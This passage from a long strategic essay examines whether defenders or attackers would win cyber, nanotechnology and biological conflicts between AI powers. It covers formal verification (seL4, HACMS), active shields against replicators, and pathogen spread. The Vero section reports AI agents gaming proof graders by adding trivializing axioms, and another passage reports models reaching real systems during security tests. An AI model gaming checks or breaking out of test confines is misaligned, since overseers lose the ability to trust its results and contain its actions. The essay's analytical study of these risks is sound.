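| Installed the patch, at the 26% rate | 11 | 44.6 |

At the turning point, the attacker has about 16 usable flaws. If finding a flaw were enough to close it, the defender would be well past that point. If only patched flaws count as closed, the attacker has slightly more than 16 left, and if the patch must also be installed, the attacker can use most of the flaws it found. Even if both sides found the same flaws, the attacker could use the 11 that nobody managed to patch.

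These numbers are only illustrative because they pool the work of seven teams, planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and the 26 percent comes from a different set of flaws. But the main difference between the rows probably doesn't depend on these details. AI may already find enough flaws in some software to favor defenders, but delays in writing and installing fixes may keep them from benefiting.

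In real software, even the search is probably far from complete. If defenders had found nearly all the flaws in a program, a new search would mostly find ones they already knew about. Garrity found 18 cases in which someone had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it, but Anthropic's list of candidate flaws was still growing by thousands a month. The 2026 data therefore do not show a turn toward defense, but they are not evidence against such a turn at higher levels of investment, because in the model attackers do well first.

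### What would change between AI powers

An AI power that ran all its own networks could avoid many of these delays. It would not have to wait for volunteers to read its reports or for thousands of companies to install a patch. If its AI could reliably confirm and repair flaws, it would not need the human review that limits Anthropic's program.

Chismon's concern about damaging a working system would remain, since an AI's repair can also cause a failure. An AI power could reduce this risk by testing repairs on a copy of its network. Attacking the copy would also give it some of the clear feedback that defenders lack today. Some equipment would still be hard to update, such as a satellite out of contact or a chip with a flaw in its circuits.

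Removing human approval also makes the defender's AI a target. CSET warns that AI components are often vulnerable and can concentrate too much control in one place. An attacker who took over the AI responsible for updates might be able to disable every machine at once. The defender would also have to trust its own AI. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means.

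Murphy and Stone note that a shortage of skilled people and the threat of arrest limit cyberattacks today, and the developers of leading models try to block their use in attacks. None of these obstacles would restrain a rival AI power, so the lack of a surge in attacks in 2026 is weak evidence of how many such a rival would launch.

New flaws might also keep appearing. CSET expects AI to make the digital world larger and more complex, and Garrity found that 28 of the flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026 were in AI products. An AI power could keep its defenses ahead by adding software only as fast as it can check it, but a rival that accepts more risk might then develop new capabilities sooner.

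## Whether formally verified software would favor the defender

Formal verification means writing a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification and having a computer check the proof. A proof that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw covers every input an attacker could try, whereas a defender who only searches for flaws never knows how many remain. If superintelligent AI made such proofs easy to produce, an AI power could remove most of the flaws that cyberattackers depend on and would no longer have to race its rivals to find them.

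### How a proof about a program works

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI writes verified software, includes a small example about a bank's ledger. The program's three operations create an account, check whether an account exists and look up a balance. The specification requires that, for every account number and ledger, if the account does not exist yet, its balance just after creation is zero.

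Suppose the program keeps the ledger as a list. It creates an account by putting an entry with a zero balance at the front, and looks up a balance by reading from the front until it reaches the right account number. The proof starts with an arbitrary ledger that lacks the account. After creation, the first entry has the right number and a balance of zero, so the lookup stops there and returns zero. The rest of the list doesn't matter, so the proof holds for every such ledger, whereas a test could only try some of them.

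The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. In Lean, a popular language for such proofs, the checker is small and experts have examined it closely. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) explains that this makes Lean well suited to AI, because the checker rejects an invalid proof however strange or clever it is. An AI power would have to trust the checker and the specification, but not the AI that wrote the proof. Other tools, such as Dafny, use automatic solvers for much of the proof, which saves work but leaves more software to trust.

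A program that erased the whole ledger before adding the new account would still satisfy the bank's specification, because the new account would have a balance of zero. Someone has to think of a second requirement, that creating one account leaves the others unchanged.

### What the seL4 proofs achieved

The leading example of verified software is seL4, a microkernel, or minimal operating system core, with about 10,000 lines of code. A kernel has full control of a computer's hardware, so one flaw in it can give an attacker the same control. The proofs show that seL4's code does exactly what its specification says. For some processors, they also show that the compiled machine code matches the source code, and that one program running on seL4 cannot read or change another's data without permission.

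*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years to develop and 20.5 to prove correct. Nine of those 20.5 person-years went into tools that later projects could reuse. It estimates that a similar new kernel would take eight person-years including its proof, about twice the effort of ordinary development for a program that size. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the original proof was about 200,000 lines long and covered 7,500 lines of code.

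Student projects and work to adapt the kernel to another type of processor had exposed 16 defects in the code before most of the verification began. Verification exposed another 144. Many of the defects were simple mistakes, such as typing errors, but Klein and colleagues say that even simple ones could often crash the kernel or create a security hole.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a defect of this kind in the verified code since the team completed the proof in 2009. Over the same period, the team found small defects in every part the proof did not cover, including the kernel's startup code and its assumptions about hardware. This comparison comes from seL4's own developers, but outside researchers got a similar result when they tested CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code). By 2011, after about six years of computer time,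 CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which they could not find errors that produced wrong machine code.

### Attacks on verified aircraft

Most software is much larger than seL4. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017, tested whether a small verified core could protect a vehicle whose other software was mostly unverified.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports that in 2013 attackers hired by DARPA broke into the computers of an unmanned Boeing helicopter and could have crashed it or flown it anywhere. Engineers then divided the software on its main computer into compartments that ran on seL4. The camera's software still ran on ordinary Linux and probably had many flaws, but an attacker who took it over could only send false data to the other compartments through a few narrow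 channels.

DARPA's *HACMS* says the attackers spent six weeks trying to break into the new system and failed. DARPA then gave them control of the camera's compartment, but they could not get out of it. They failed again in 2017 while the helicopter was flying with test pilots aboard, even though they had all the source code.

Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the attacking team's final report, calls the security unprecedented against many important kinds of attack but says that vulnerabilities remained. The team could make one aircraft leave its permitted area because the specification did not match what the designers wanted. It could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because the engineers had poorly modeled how quickly the vehicle could slow down. Communications were vulnerable because HACMS had mostly left them out. Some engineers also misunderstood what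 their tools guaranteed. DARPA's claim that nobody has hacked the system since is therefore best read as referring to the isolation between compartments.

### The case for defense dominance

In the vulnerability model, the attacker's expected number of zero days depends on both how many flaws the software contains and how many each side finds. Suppose each side can find up to 10 flaws.

| Flaws in the software | Expected zero days |
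|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 9 |
| 20 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 |

Removing the first 900 of 1,000 flaws hardly affects the attacker. Nearly all of the benefit comes from removing the last 100, which is very difficult to do by searching for them one at a time. A proof can rule out whole classes of flaws at once. The seL4 proof, for example, rules out all buffer overflows in the verified code. These are flaws that let a program write past the end of the memory set aside for it.

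If no flaws remain in a program, an attacker gains nothing by searching harder. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, a verified program has local defense superiority against attacks through its code, and an AI power that verified everything an attacker could reach would have defensive saturation.

Proofs would also leave fewer patches waiting to be installed, because the flaws they rule out never need fixing. New features need not introduce flaws of these kinds either. After every change to seL4, computers recheck the proofs and show which ones need more work.

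Isolation reduces the amount of code that needs a proof. The flaws in the helicopter's camera software remained, but an attacker could not use them to reach the flight controls. If an AI power confined its old software the same way, it could get much of the benefit before it had rewritten everything.

Even if verification cost as much as it does when people do the work, an AI power could probably afford a great deal of it. Klein and colleagues put the cost of seL4 and its proof at $362 per line of code and estimated $127 for a similar new kernel. At the lower figure, 54 million lines, the amount of code searched in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, would cost about $7 billion, or about half the cost of replacing the missile-defense interceptors that US forces used against Iran. Proofs about larger programs might cost more per line because more parts interact. The shortage of experts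 has probably been a bigger obstacle than money.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) expect AI to remove that obstacle by making proofs routine. Their main concern is keeping advanced AI under control, but routine proofs would also help a defender against a rival.

### How well AI writes proofs about software

AI can practice writing proofs on a huge scale because a proof checker can test every attempt reliably and with little compute. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) notes that the results can serve as training rewards. Its system also creates new exercises automatically by translating programs into Lean and writing specifications for them.

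AI already writes substantial proofs. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI programming agent, helped verify more than thirty published algorithms, including some difficult ones for analyzing networks. Such general-purpose agents now outperform systems built specifically for proofs, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026).

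Larger projects are harder. *Vero* contains 43 software projects with several parts each. An AI agent has 90 minutes to write the code for a project and prove that it meets every specification. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 27 projects, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 8. GPT-5.5 proved 87 percent of the individual specifications, but the code could still violate any that were left unproved. These results predate the GPT-6 models that solved AISI's hardest cyber range, so they probably understate what AI can do now.

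Progress in mathematics has been faster still. *Formal Proof with LLMs* (Kaliszyk, 2026) reports that language models wrote 78,277 lines of formalized topology in 19 active days using Isabelle, the proof system used to verify seL4. At that rate, they could write 200,000 lines, the length of the original seL4 proof, in about seven weeks.

But the topology came from a text that already set out the definitions and theorems. To verify software, someone must first find its invariants, which are facts that stay true however the program runs, such as that no two programs own the same piece of memory. Finding and proving invariants took 80 percent of the effort in the longest stage of the seL4 proof. AI also did worst at this task in *Vero*. Agents tended to try to prove each specification separately, when they needed to find a few shared facts from which many of them would follow. Skill at mathematics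 therefore helps more with the individual steps of a software proof than with deciding what to prove first.

Tests such as *Vero* also contain little concurrent software, in which many processes run at once and may interfere with one another. An AI power's networks would contain a lot of it. Even the multicore version of seL4 is still unverified.

AI could make software slower in order to make it easier to verify. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent had replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. The slowdown could be a disadvantage for a power whose weapons have to react faster than a rival's. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) offers a possible remedy, in which agents look for a faster version of a program and prove that it is equivalent to the original. Verified software need not be slow, since the helicopter's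 pilots noticed no difference.

Some agents in *Vero* also tried to cheat. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to complete, the grader rejected 14 percent because of tricks, which can include adding an axiom that makes the proof trivial. An AI power would have to protect its axioms and specifications as carefully as its code, especially if it did not fully trust the AI doing the work.

### What a proof leaves open

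More verification helps with wrong specifications if it checks them against simpler requirements. The seL4 team proved, for example, that a kernel matching its specification would keep programs isolated, and this took about a fifth as much work as the proof of correctness. Two teams could also write specifications independently and compare them. But no proof can show that people have asked for everything they want, and *Vero*'s checks can detect contradictory specifications but can't establish whether a consistent one is right.

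**Hardware faults.** seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives the example of a hardware fault in which a cosmic ray changes a value in memory. Redundancy works well against such accidents. If three computers each calculate a result, the majority answer is used, and each computer has an independent one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance that at least two fail is about three in a million. Redundancy offers little protection against sabotage or a design error that affects all three computers. Engineers can extend proofs to chip designs and to the small pieces of low-level code that seL4's proofs currently assume to be correct, but they still have to assume that the physical chip matches the design.

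**Side channels.** A side channel reveals information through something the proof did not model, such as time, heat or power use. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake. An attacker who can measure the delay learns when each letter is right, and needs at most 208 guesses instead of up to 209 billion. The program may still meet its specification. The seL4 proof of confidentiality does not cover timing, and *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) treats protection against timing attacks as work in progress. More verification could close the known channels if chipmakers specified exactly how long each operation takes. Running secret work on separate, shielded machines also guards against unknown channels, but uses more hardware.

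**Broken encryption.** The HACMS engineers assumed that nobody could guess their encryption keys. A proof can show that software carries out an encryption method correctly, but nobody has proved that the methods in common use are impossible to break, and a superintelligence might find a way to break them. An AI power could avoid this risk for its most important messages by using a one-time pad, which is a random key, as long as the message, that the two ends share in advance and never reuse. This is provably secure, but someone has to deliver and guard the keys.

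An attacker could compromise the software supply chain by altering a compiler so that it inserts a backdoor into every program it produces. Verification protects the seL4 kernel against this on processors for which an automatic tool confirms that the machine code matches the source, but it does not protect against a secret circuit added at a chip factory. To guard against such circuits, a power needs either secure factories and physical inspection, or chips from independent factories whose outputs it can compare.

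**Stolen credentials and persuaded insiders.** The helicopter's software was supposed to obey any properly authenticated command, and a thief with the right key can send one. So can an authorized person or AI that an enemy has bribed, threatened or deceived. Verification can at least enforce limits on what one key can do, and it helps to require several people or systems to approve dangerous commands. But an argument or trick that works on one copy of an AI would probably work on identical copies, so the approvers should differ from one another.

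**Physical seizure.** An enemy that captures a computer can study its chips, replace parts or switch it off. The main defenses are guards and hardware that erases its keys when someone opens it, while spare machines elsewhere keep the service running. Verification contributes little beyond ensuring that one captured machine has no authority over the rest.

### How much of the world proofs can cover

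Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proofs well beyond computers. They claim physical and social systems can also be modeled precisely, so people could require even an AI nobody understands to prove an action safe before taking it. They call this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI (AI with general human-level abilities or better).

Dickson disagrees in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with the rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares what such proofs would require in biology to a thousand years of progress. Superintelligent research might supply much of the missing science, but a defender would still have to find out exactly what is happening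 inside a living body or an enemy's factory.

In a reply to Dickson, Omohundro (apparently the author) argues that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be proved. HACMS did this by dividing the helicopter's software into compartments and keeping the connections between them simple. The approach works when the defender controls the design. A defender can redesign its own computers to make proofs easier, but not an enemy's missiles or the way a disease spreads.

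The argument for defense dominance in cyber conflict requires a much weaker claim than the one Tegmark and Omohundro make. A defender only has to prove properties of code and data access, which are already formal objects, and even *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly favors using AI to build verified software. Its objections are that verified tools cannot replace safety work on general AI, and that a developer who relied on them instead of general AI would fall behind.

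That objection matters for AI powers because their most important software would be AI itself. Nobody knows how to write a complete specification for good military judgment. An attacker could leave every verified program intact and feed the AI false information that leads it to a disastrous decision. A verified program could sit between the AI and its weapons and block actions outside fixed limits, but tight limits would also stop the AI from responding to situations its designers had not foreseen.

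### Which attacks would fail and which would remain

Verified software would give defenders a very large advantage against attackers who use flaws in code to take over computers remotely, and a similar advantage against attackers who control one program and want to spread to others. Forging orders would also become very difficult as long as the encryption held and the keys stayed secret. Much of today's cyber conflict relies on these methods, and attackers could not overcome the defense by spending more on searching for flaws.

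Espionage would be harder but would probably continue, because a spy can use a side channel or a disloyal insider without taking control of any system. The attacker would often need to get close to the target or prepare years in advance, perhaps by tampering with chips before the defender installs them. An AI power that made its own chips and kept its most secret work in guarded buildings would leave few openings, but one that bought equipment from a rival's suppliers might leave many.

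Formal verification would help least against attacks that stop a system from working. The HACMS engineers excluded radio jamming and attempts to overwhelm the radio link from their example, and verifying software does not add bandwidth. Redundant links would help, at a cost that depends on how much jamming or traffic the attacker can generate. An attacker could also bomb the data center, and the balance would then depend on weapons and physical defenses.

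The transition could be dangerous even if the result favored defenders. An AI power that replaced its software a year before its rival would be protected from many cyberattacks while the rival was still exposed to them. The protected power would have a temporary reason to attack, and the rival would have a reason to strike first by other means. The reply to Dickson also predicts that the move to provably safe systems will be very difficult and may involve great loss of life. Confining old software in verified compartments could shorten the period of unequal protection, since a power can do this without first proving that software correct.

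## Engineering projections of molecular nanotechnology and active shields

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed use of microscopic machinery to build products by guiding molecules into place, with almost every atom placed where the designer intended. Nobody has built such machinery, but engineers have used chemistry and physics to estimate what it could do. Some expect weapons that copy themselves and factories that could produce an arsenal in days. Their main proposal for defense is the active shield, a standing system of machines that would find and destroy hostile ones. Verified software protects computers that the defender designed, but an active shield would also have to protect soil, seawater and living bodies, which the defender did not design.

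### Assemblers as weapons

*Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), an expanded edition of the engineer K. Eric Drexler's 1986 book, describes machines called assemblers that could make almost anything out of common materials, including more assemblers. A machine that copies itself is called a replicator. In the 1986 text, Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen, outcompete real bacteria and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This became known as the gray goo problem.

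He also worried about what states would do with assemblers. A state could use them to mass-produce its existing weapons in better materials. Because engineers already understand how atoms behave, it could also design new weapons before the first assembler existed and start producing them as soon as it had one. The first state to build an assembler might therefore gain a decisive military force within days.

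Drexler considers replicators potentially more destructive than nuclear weapons, which require rare isotopes and large amounts of specialized equipment. A single replicator made of ordinary elements might be enough to destroy all life. Unlike bombs, microscopic machines could also infiltrate, seize and govern territory. The nuclear powers were protected because they could destroy one another but could hardly conquer one another. If Drexler is right, an AI power might not be able to rely on the same protection.

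### What a short lead is worth

If two powers' stocks of machines double every T days and one power starts L days earlier, its stock stays 2^(L/T) times as large as the other's. With one doubling a day, a three-day lead makes it 8 times as large. Growth from one gram to 1,000 tonnes takes 30 doublings, since 2³⁰ is about a billion.

| Doubling time | Advantage from a one-day lead | Advantage from a three-day lead | Time from 1 gram to 1,000 tonnes |
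|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 times | 8 times | 30 days |
| 6 hours | 16 times | 4,096 times | 7.5 days |
| 3 hours | 256 times | 17 million times | 3.75 days |

Most of these leads would overcome a 3:1 balance in the defender's favor. Drexler notes that countries could once fall several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance, but that with fast replicators "a lag of a single day could be fatal."

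The advantage of a lead lasts only while both sides can keep doubling. A power eventually runs short of materials, energy or ways to get rid of waste heat. With daily doubling, a rival three days behind reaches the same limit three days later, unless the leader attacks first. A small lead could therefore decide a conflict during the buildup but hardly matter once both sides have finished growing, when the size of each side's territory and energy supply would matter more.

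### When a stockpile beats a faster replicator

*On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers* proposes standing factories that make defensive machines which cannot copy themselves, so a defender would not have to start from one gram. The factories could produce huge numbers of these machines before a single replicator finished its first copy. The replicators might also be unable to fight while copying themselves.

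A simple model shows when this works. Suppose a shield with a mass of S tonnes can destroy kS tonnes of replicators a day, and R tonnes of replicators double every T days. The replicators add R × ln 2 / T tonnes a day, so the shield wins if

kS > R × ln 2 / T

when it engages them. The table below assumes a stockpile of 1,000 tonnes that can destroy its own mass in replicators every day (k = 1). The shortest doubling time comes from *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, which describes about 50 doublings in 90 minutes, or one every 108 seconds.

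| Replicators double every | Largest outbreak the shield can stop | Time for 1 gram to reach that size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,443 tonnes | 30 days |
| 1 hour | 60 tonnes | 26 hours |
| 108 seconds | 1.8 tonnes | 37 minutes |

The shield never grows in this model, yet it beats even the fastest replicators if it reaches them in time. A stockpile ten times as large can deal with an outbreak ten times as large, so the defender can respond 3.3 doublings later. That is more than three days if replicators double daily but only six minutes if they double every 108 seconds. A defender can therefore make up for late detection with a larger stockpile when replicators are slow, but when they are fast it needs to have the shield nearby and find the outbreak almost immediately.

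### Heat as a speed limit and an alarm

Replicators that ate living matter would give off heat as they broke molecules apart and built new ones. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, was the first quantitative study of what he calls global ecophagy, in which replicators convert the world's living matter into copies of themselves. It assumes that they would release about 100 megajoules per kilogram converted. Replicators working slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to finish. Faster replicators would release heat faster and be easier to detect. If warming is proportional to the rate of heat release, finishing in 10 months would warm the Earth by about 8°C.

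Heat also casts doubt on the 90-minute scenario. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* imagines that an attacker has already spread seeds throughout the world's living matter, so the replicators no longer have to travel. But converting one kilogram of matter per square meter of ground in 90 minutes, at 100 megajoules per kilogram, would release 18.5 kilowatts per square meter. That is more than 18 times the power of full sunlight, and the surface would have to reach nearly 500°C to radiate it away. The replicators would probably have to use far less energy than Freitas assumed, or work far more slowly.

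Freitas concluded that careful monitoring could detect every scenario he examined early enough for a defense to respond. He recommended continuous infrared surveillance by satellite to find new hotspots, along with research on global detection systems and on ways to tell friendly machines from hostile ones. The warning time depends on how fast the replicators double. Suppose a satellite detects a hotspot of 1.2 megawatts, the heat from converting one tonne of material a day. Replicators that double daily would reach 1,000 tonnes about nine days later. Replicators that double hourly would produce the same heat at a smaller total mass, but they would reach 1,000 tonnes in about 14 hours.

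An attacker could also spread the replicators out. Over 1,000 square kilometers, 1.2 megawatts is about a thousandth of a watt per square meter, far too little to stand out against sunlight. Defenders would then have to supplement satellites by sampling the air, water and soil for the machines themselves. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* calls for a defense that can recognize stealthy replication even at very low concentrations. Freitas's heat limit is therefore a stronger safeguard against a rapid attack on the whole biosphere than against the early stages of a slow, scattered one.

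### Factories instead of free-living replicators

Drexler later concluded that manufacturing doesn't need tiny self-replicating machines. He considered them needlessly complex and inefficient compared with nanofactories, fixed systems of desktop size or larger that would use prepared chemicals. In 2004, he and Chris Phoenix argued that such factories need not be able to move around or live off natural materials, so runaway replication would result only from a deliberate and difficult engineering project. They thought a more serious danger was that states could make powerful but ordinary, non-replicating weapons in unprecedented quantities.

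*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Freitas and Ralph Merkle, likewise describes manufacturing devices that do nothing outside their factory. It concludes that gray goo would have almost no military value, though someone might use it for blackmail. This conclusion is convincing if the attacker wants to capture territory or depends on the biosphere. An AI power that needed neither territory nor the biosphere might find gray goo more useful.

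Nanofactories would prevent accidents with free-living replicators but could still multiply quickly. Drexler projects that a 10-kilogram factory could make 10 kilograms of products in hours or less. If each factory could copy itself in five hours, one could become more than 1,000 tonnes of factories in 17 doublings, or about three and a half days. Drexler expects raw materials to be the main cost, at about a dollar per kilogram. At that price, the material for 1,000 tonnes of weapons would cost $1 million, a quarter of the price of one Patriot interceptor.

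Interceptors would become cheap too, so the effect on the balance would depend on how many were needed to stop each weapon. If OD-scaling applied, with growing investment favoring attackers at first and defenders later, two powers might pass through the first stage within days, as long as both could keep their factories supplied.

Nanofactories and their supplies could also be targets. Unlike a free-living replicator, which carries its means of production with it, a large nanofactory complex needs electricity, prepared chemicals and a way to get rid of heat. An attacker that found the factories or their supplies early might stop an arsenal from growing, which would give both sides a reason to strike first. Burying and scattering the factories would reduce that incentive.

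### The case for active shields

Drexler based his confidence in active shields partly on existing defenses. Immune systems hold off bacteria even though evolution shaped both, and police and armies often defeat attackers with similar abilities. A shield could also have far more hardware than its opponents. Drexler thought that if AI did a million years' worth of human engineering in one year, the shield's builders might understand the limits of technology well enough to defend against every physically possible threat.

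Drexler's argument for active shields applies to a world with one dominant power. He expected the first power with assemblers to gain an overwhelming lead and prevent its rivals from catching up. The shield would then only have to stop attackers who secretly gathered resources inside the territory it protected. Drexler did not claim to know who would win if rivals with assemblers kept building weapons against each other. His argument therefore gives little reason to expect defenders to win between equal AI powers, even if he is entirely right about the technology.

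Knowing every possible weapon would not guarantee a defense against each one. A mature shield would be the best that physics allows, but so would the replicators it faced. Biological immune systems offer only limited reassurance, because animals still die of infections and most bacteria have not evolved to kill every host. An intelligent enemy could study the shield and design an attack to exploit its weaknesses.

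### Telling hostile machines from harmless ones

A shield could look for dangerous behavior, such as unauthorized copying, but an attacker's machines might stay inactive until they had spread. The shield could instead destroy every machine it did not recognize. In a mailing-list discussion of active shields, Finney (1999) imagined machines spread throughout the ecosystem that would target anything harmful "or perhaps just unapproved."

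An active shield can check whether a machine is approved more easily than it can determine what the machine is meant to do. Each friendly machine could carry a secret key and use it to answer a coded challenge. The shield would ignore machines that answered correctly and attack the rest. An enemy that captured a friendly machine might extract its key, but giving different machines different keys would limit the damage from each theft. The check might also require more computing equipment than the smallest machines could hold.

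The rule also requires control over everything in the area. An AI power could ban unapproved machines on its own territory, but in a shared ocean, a shield enforcing the same rule would destroy a rival's harmless sensors or industrial equipment. The shield would also fail against engineered pathogens, or hostile machines that closely resembled living cells, unless it could distinguish them from the natural organisms it was supposed to leave alone.

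### Covering soil and sea

In a mailing-list exchange called *Goo prophylaxis*, Bostrom (1997) asked whether it might be much cheaper to blow a hole in a shield that only guarded a border than to rebuild it. An attacker could then send replicators into the undefended interior. Sandberg (1997) replied that animals face the same problem and solve it with both a skin and an immune system that fills the body. He thought active shields were feasible but unlikely to be perfect, and noted that immune systems use a lot of energy.

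A shield that fills the interior has little mass in any one place. If 1,000 tonnes of machines covered the Earth's surface evenly, each square meter would have about two micrograms, or 20 milligrams per hectare. Under the earlier assumptions, that is far too little to stop a one-gram seed from growing, although the same 1,000 tonnes could easily destroy the seed if all the machines were nearby.

To stop a one-gram seed of replicators that doubles daily, in any hectare and without help from elsewhere, the shield would need 0.69 grams per hectare, or about 35,000 tonnes worldwide. At a dollar per kilogram, the materials would cost $35 million. If the replicators doubled every 108 seconds, the shield would need 28 million tonnes, or $28 billion of materials. These costs leave out energy and maintenance, and the calculation assumes that machines can reach any point in their own hectare instantly.

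The figure of 0.69 grams per hectare also does not account for depth. The oceans contain about 1.3 billion cubic kilometers of water. If they are divided into layers one meter deep, with 0.69 grams per hectare in each layer, a defense against replicators that double daily would weigh over 90 million tonnes. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also treats attacks through the air and oceans as the worst cases.

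As in the invasion model, concentration helps the attacker. Doubling the seed from one gram to two would require the defender to add 35,000 tonnes of shield on the surface alone. A mobile reserve avoids most of this disadvantage if sensors detect the seed quickly. When replicators double daily, a reserve that takes a day to arrive faces two grams instead of one. If they doubled every 108 seconds, an hour's delay would allow 33 doublings, enough to turn one gram into more than 8,000 tonnes, though heat would probably prevent such rapid growth.

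An imperfect shield might still be good enough if it reliably finds each outbreak while it is small. A surviving replicator can start another outbreak, unlike a drone that gets through, which causes limited damage, but the shield can keep suppressing these outbreaks indefinitely. The danger is an attack that starts in many places at once and uses up the shield's reserves.

### The shield as a weapon

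Machines that can find and dismantle an enemy's replicators could probably dismantle the enemy's other equipment too. Drexler recognized that defensive forces often threaten others, and he intended active shields to protect without threatening. His example was automated defenses in space that would fire only at huge missile launches and could not tell one side's missiles from another's. Such a system could not enforce a blockade or support one side's first strike. Rivals could inspect its key designs, components and production steps without learning every technology needed to build it.

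This is harder for a shield against replicators, which must respond to small groups of machines and may need a list of approved machines to recognize its owner's equipment. Changing that list could turn the shield into a weapon. Verified software could restrict who changes the list, but a rival would also need to know that the machines it inspected were the same as the trillions already in its soil. If a rival refused to admit the shield's machines, replicators might grow undetected across a large area.

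Permanent rules would reassure rivals but leave the shield unable to respond to new weapons. This tradeoff becomes less severe at technological maturity, although an enemy could still find an unexpected way to use existing weapons. Alternatively, several powers could run the defense together or maintain overlapping systems. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* uses the term "multipolar active shields." Such shields suit a world of several AI powers better than one controlled by a single leader would.

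### The period before a shield exists

Weapons might be much easier to build than a defense against all of them. A replicator only has to work in one environment, while a shield has to work almost everywhere and leave harmless things alone. The shield's builders would also need to test it against dangerous replicators, and tests in a sealed laboratory might not show how it would behave in a forest or an ocean.

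Drexler proposed that the leading powers keep a comfortable lead and use it to develop the shield. They would work in sealed laboratories, restrict what their first assemblers could make, and keep some details secret. He acknowledged that a secret military program might cause rivals to attack while they still could. He also rejected a simple balance of power, comparing it to two frightened gunmen with their weapons drawn, either of whom could remove the other's threat by firing first.

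He considered joint development more practical than it sounds, because both sides would be working toward a shared goal. Each side's inspectors would need close access to the other's laboratories, as they would under a reliable arms-control agreement. But he warned that joint development could give each side new weapons before either had a shield. AI could shorten the period without a shield by speeding up design. It would not help if weapons research accelerated just as much, or if building and testing the shield took longer than building the first weapons.

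### Whether the technology is possible

The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued that assemblers were impossible. A chemical reaction involves many atoms in a very small space. In Smalley's view, the "fingers" needed to control them all would be too thick to fit, and atoms would stick to the fingers instead of going where the designer wanted. He added that enzymes can carry out precise reactions, but the ones we know work in water and cannot make many of the materials Drexler had in mind.

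Drexler replied that his designs would hold reactive molecules in position without such fingers and let ordinary chemical forces complete the reactions, much as enzymes and ribosomes do, but with machinery guiding the molecules. This answers the objection that every atom needs its own finger, though it does not show that a complete set of reactions exists for building the machinery, or that the machinery would work quickly with few errors.

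In 2006, a US National Research Council committee reviewed the feasibility of molecular manufacturing. It found that one could calculate such systems' speed, error rates and efficiency in theory, but not predict with confidence what engineers would achieve. It recommended funding experiments that connect the theory to working demonstrations. Drexler welcomed the report as an informed scientific judgment. His production times are still estimates for a possible design, with no factory yet to check them against.

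The grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, which prefers the term "atomically precise manufacturing," later also found no consensus on feasibility and little explicit academic attention to the subject. In a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2015), Drexler explained that "nanotechnology" now often refers to largely unrelated work on materials and very small devices. Heavy spending on nanotechnology is therefore not evidence of comparable progress toward nanofactories.

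As of 2026, nobody appears to have demonstrated a general-purpose nanofactory or an artificial assembler that can copy itself. Researchers can do some of the necessary steps separately, such as moving single atoms with scanning probe microscopes, folding DNA into precise structures and designing proteins with AI. To build a nanofactory, they would also have to make many kinds of parts reliably, join them into moving machinery and run enormous numbers of these machines in parallel.

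Superintelligent AI might solve those problems quickly or discover that some of Drexler's designs cannot work. If molecular manufacturing proved impossible, factories run by ordinary robots could still build more factories, but probably much more slowly. If the number of factories doubled every year, a three-day lead would give the leader less than 1 percent more factories than its rival, and even a three-month lead would give it only about 19 percent more.

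## Biological weapons between powers that do not depend on biology

A biological weapon uses a disease-causing organism or a toxin to harm people, animals or crops. A contagious one multiplies after release. Engineers have projected self-replicating machines that would do the same, but contagious diseases already exist. The value of biological weapons in a conflict between AI powers depends on how much each side still needs living things. A state with human citizens could lose nearly everything to a pandemic that might do no damage to an AI system running its own robotic factories and power plants.

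### Why biology seems to favor attackers

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei, who heads Anthropic, gives the usual reason for thinking that biology favors attackers. A pathogen such as a virus spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it and then organize vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. He expects much of the damage to happen before defenders respond, unless they respond extremely fast.

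Suppose 100 people catch a disease and the number of infections doubles every four days. In 100 days, which would be a very short time to develop, make and deliver a new vaccine, the number would double 25 times, to more than three billion if the disease did not start running out of people to infect. With a 20-day response, it would double only five times, to 3,200. Superintelligent AI might design a vaccine in hours, but factories would still have to make the doses and people would still have to deliver them.

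*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (Turner, 2025) summarizes a paper from the research organization RAND that compares attackers and defenders in five ways. Attackers have the advantage in four: pathogens spread faster than countermeasures, attacks cost less than defenses, attackers can choose among many pathogens while defenders must prepare for all of them, and attackers can tolerate repeated failure. Defenders have the advantage only in access to money, equipment and open science.

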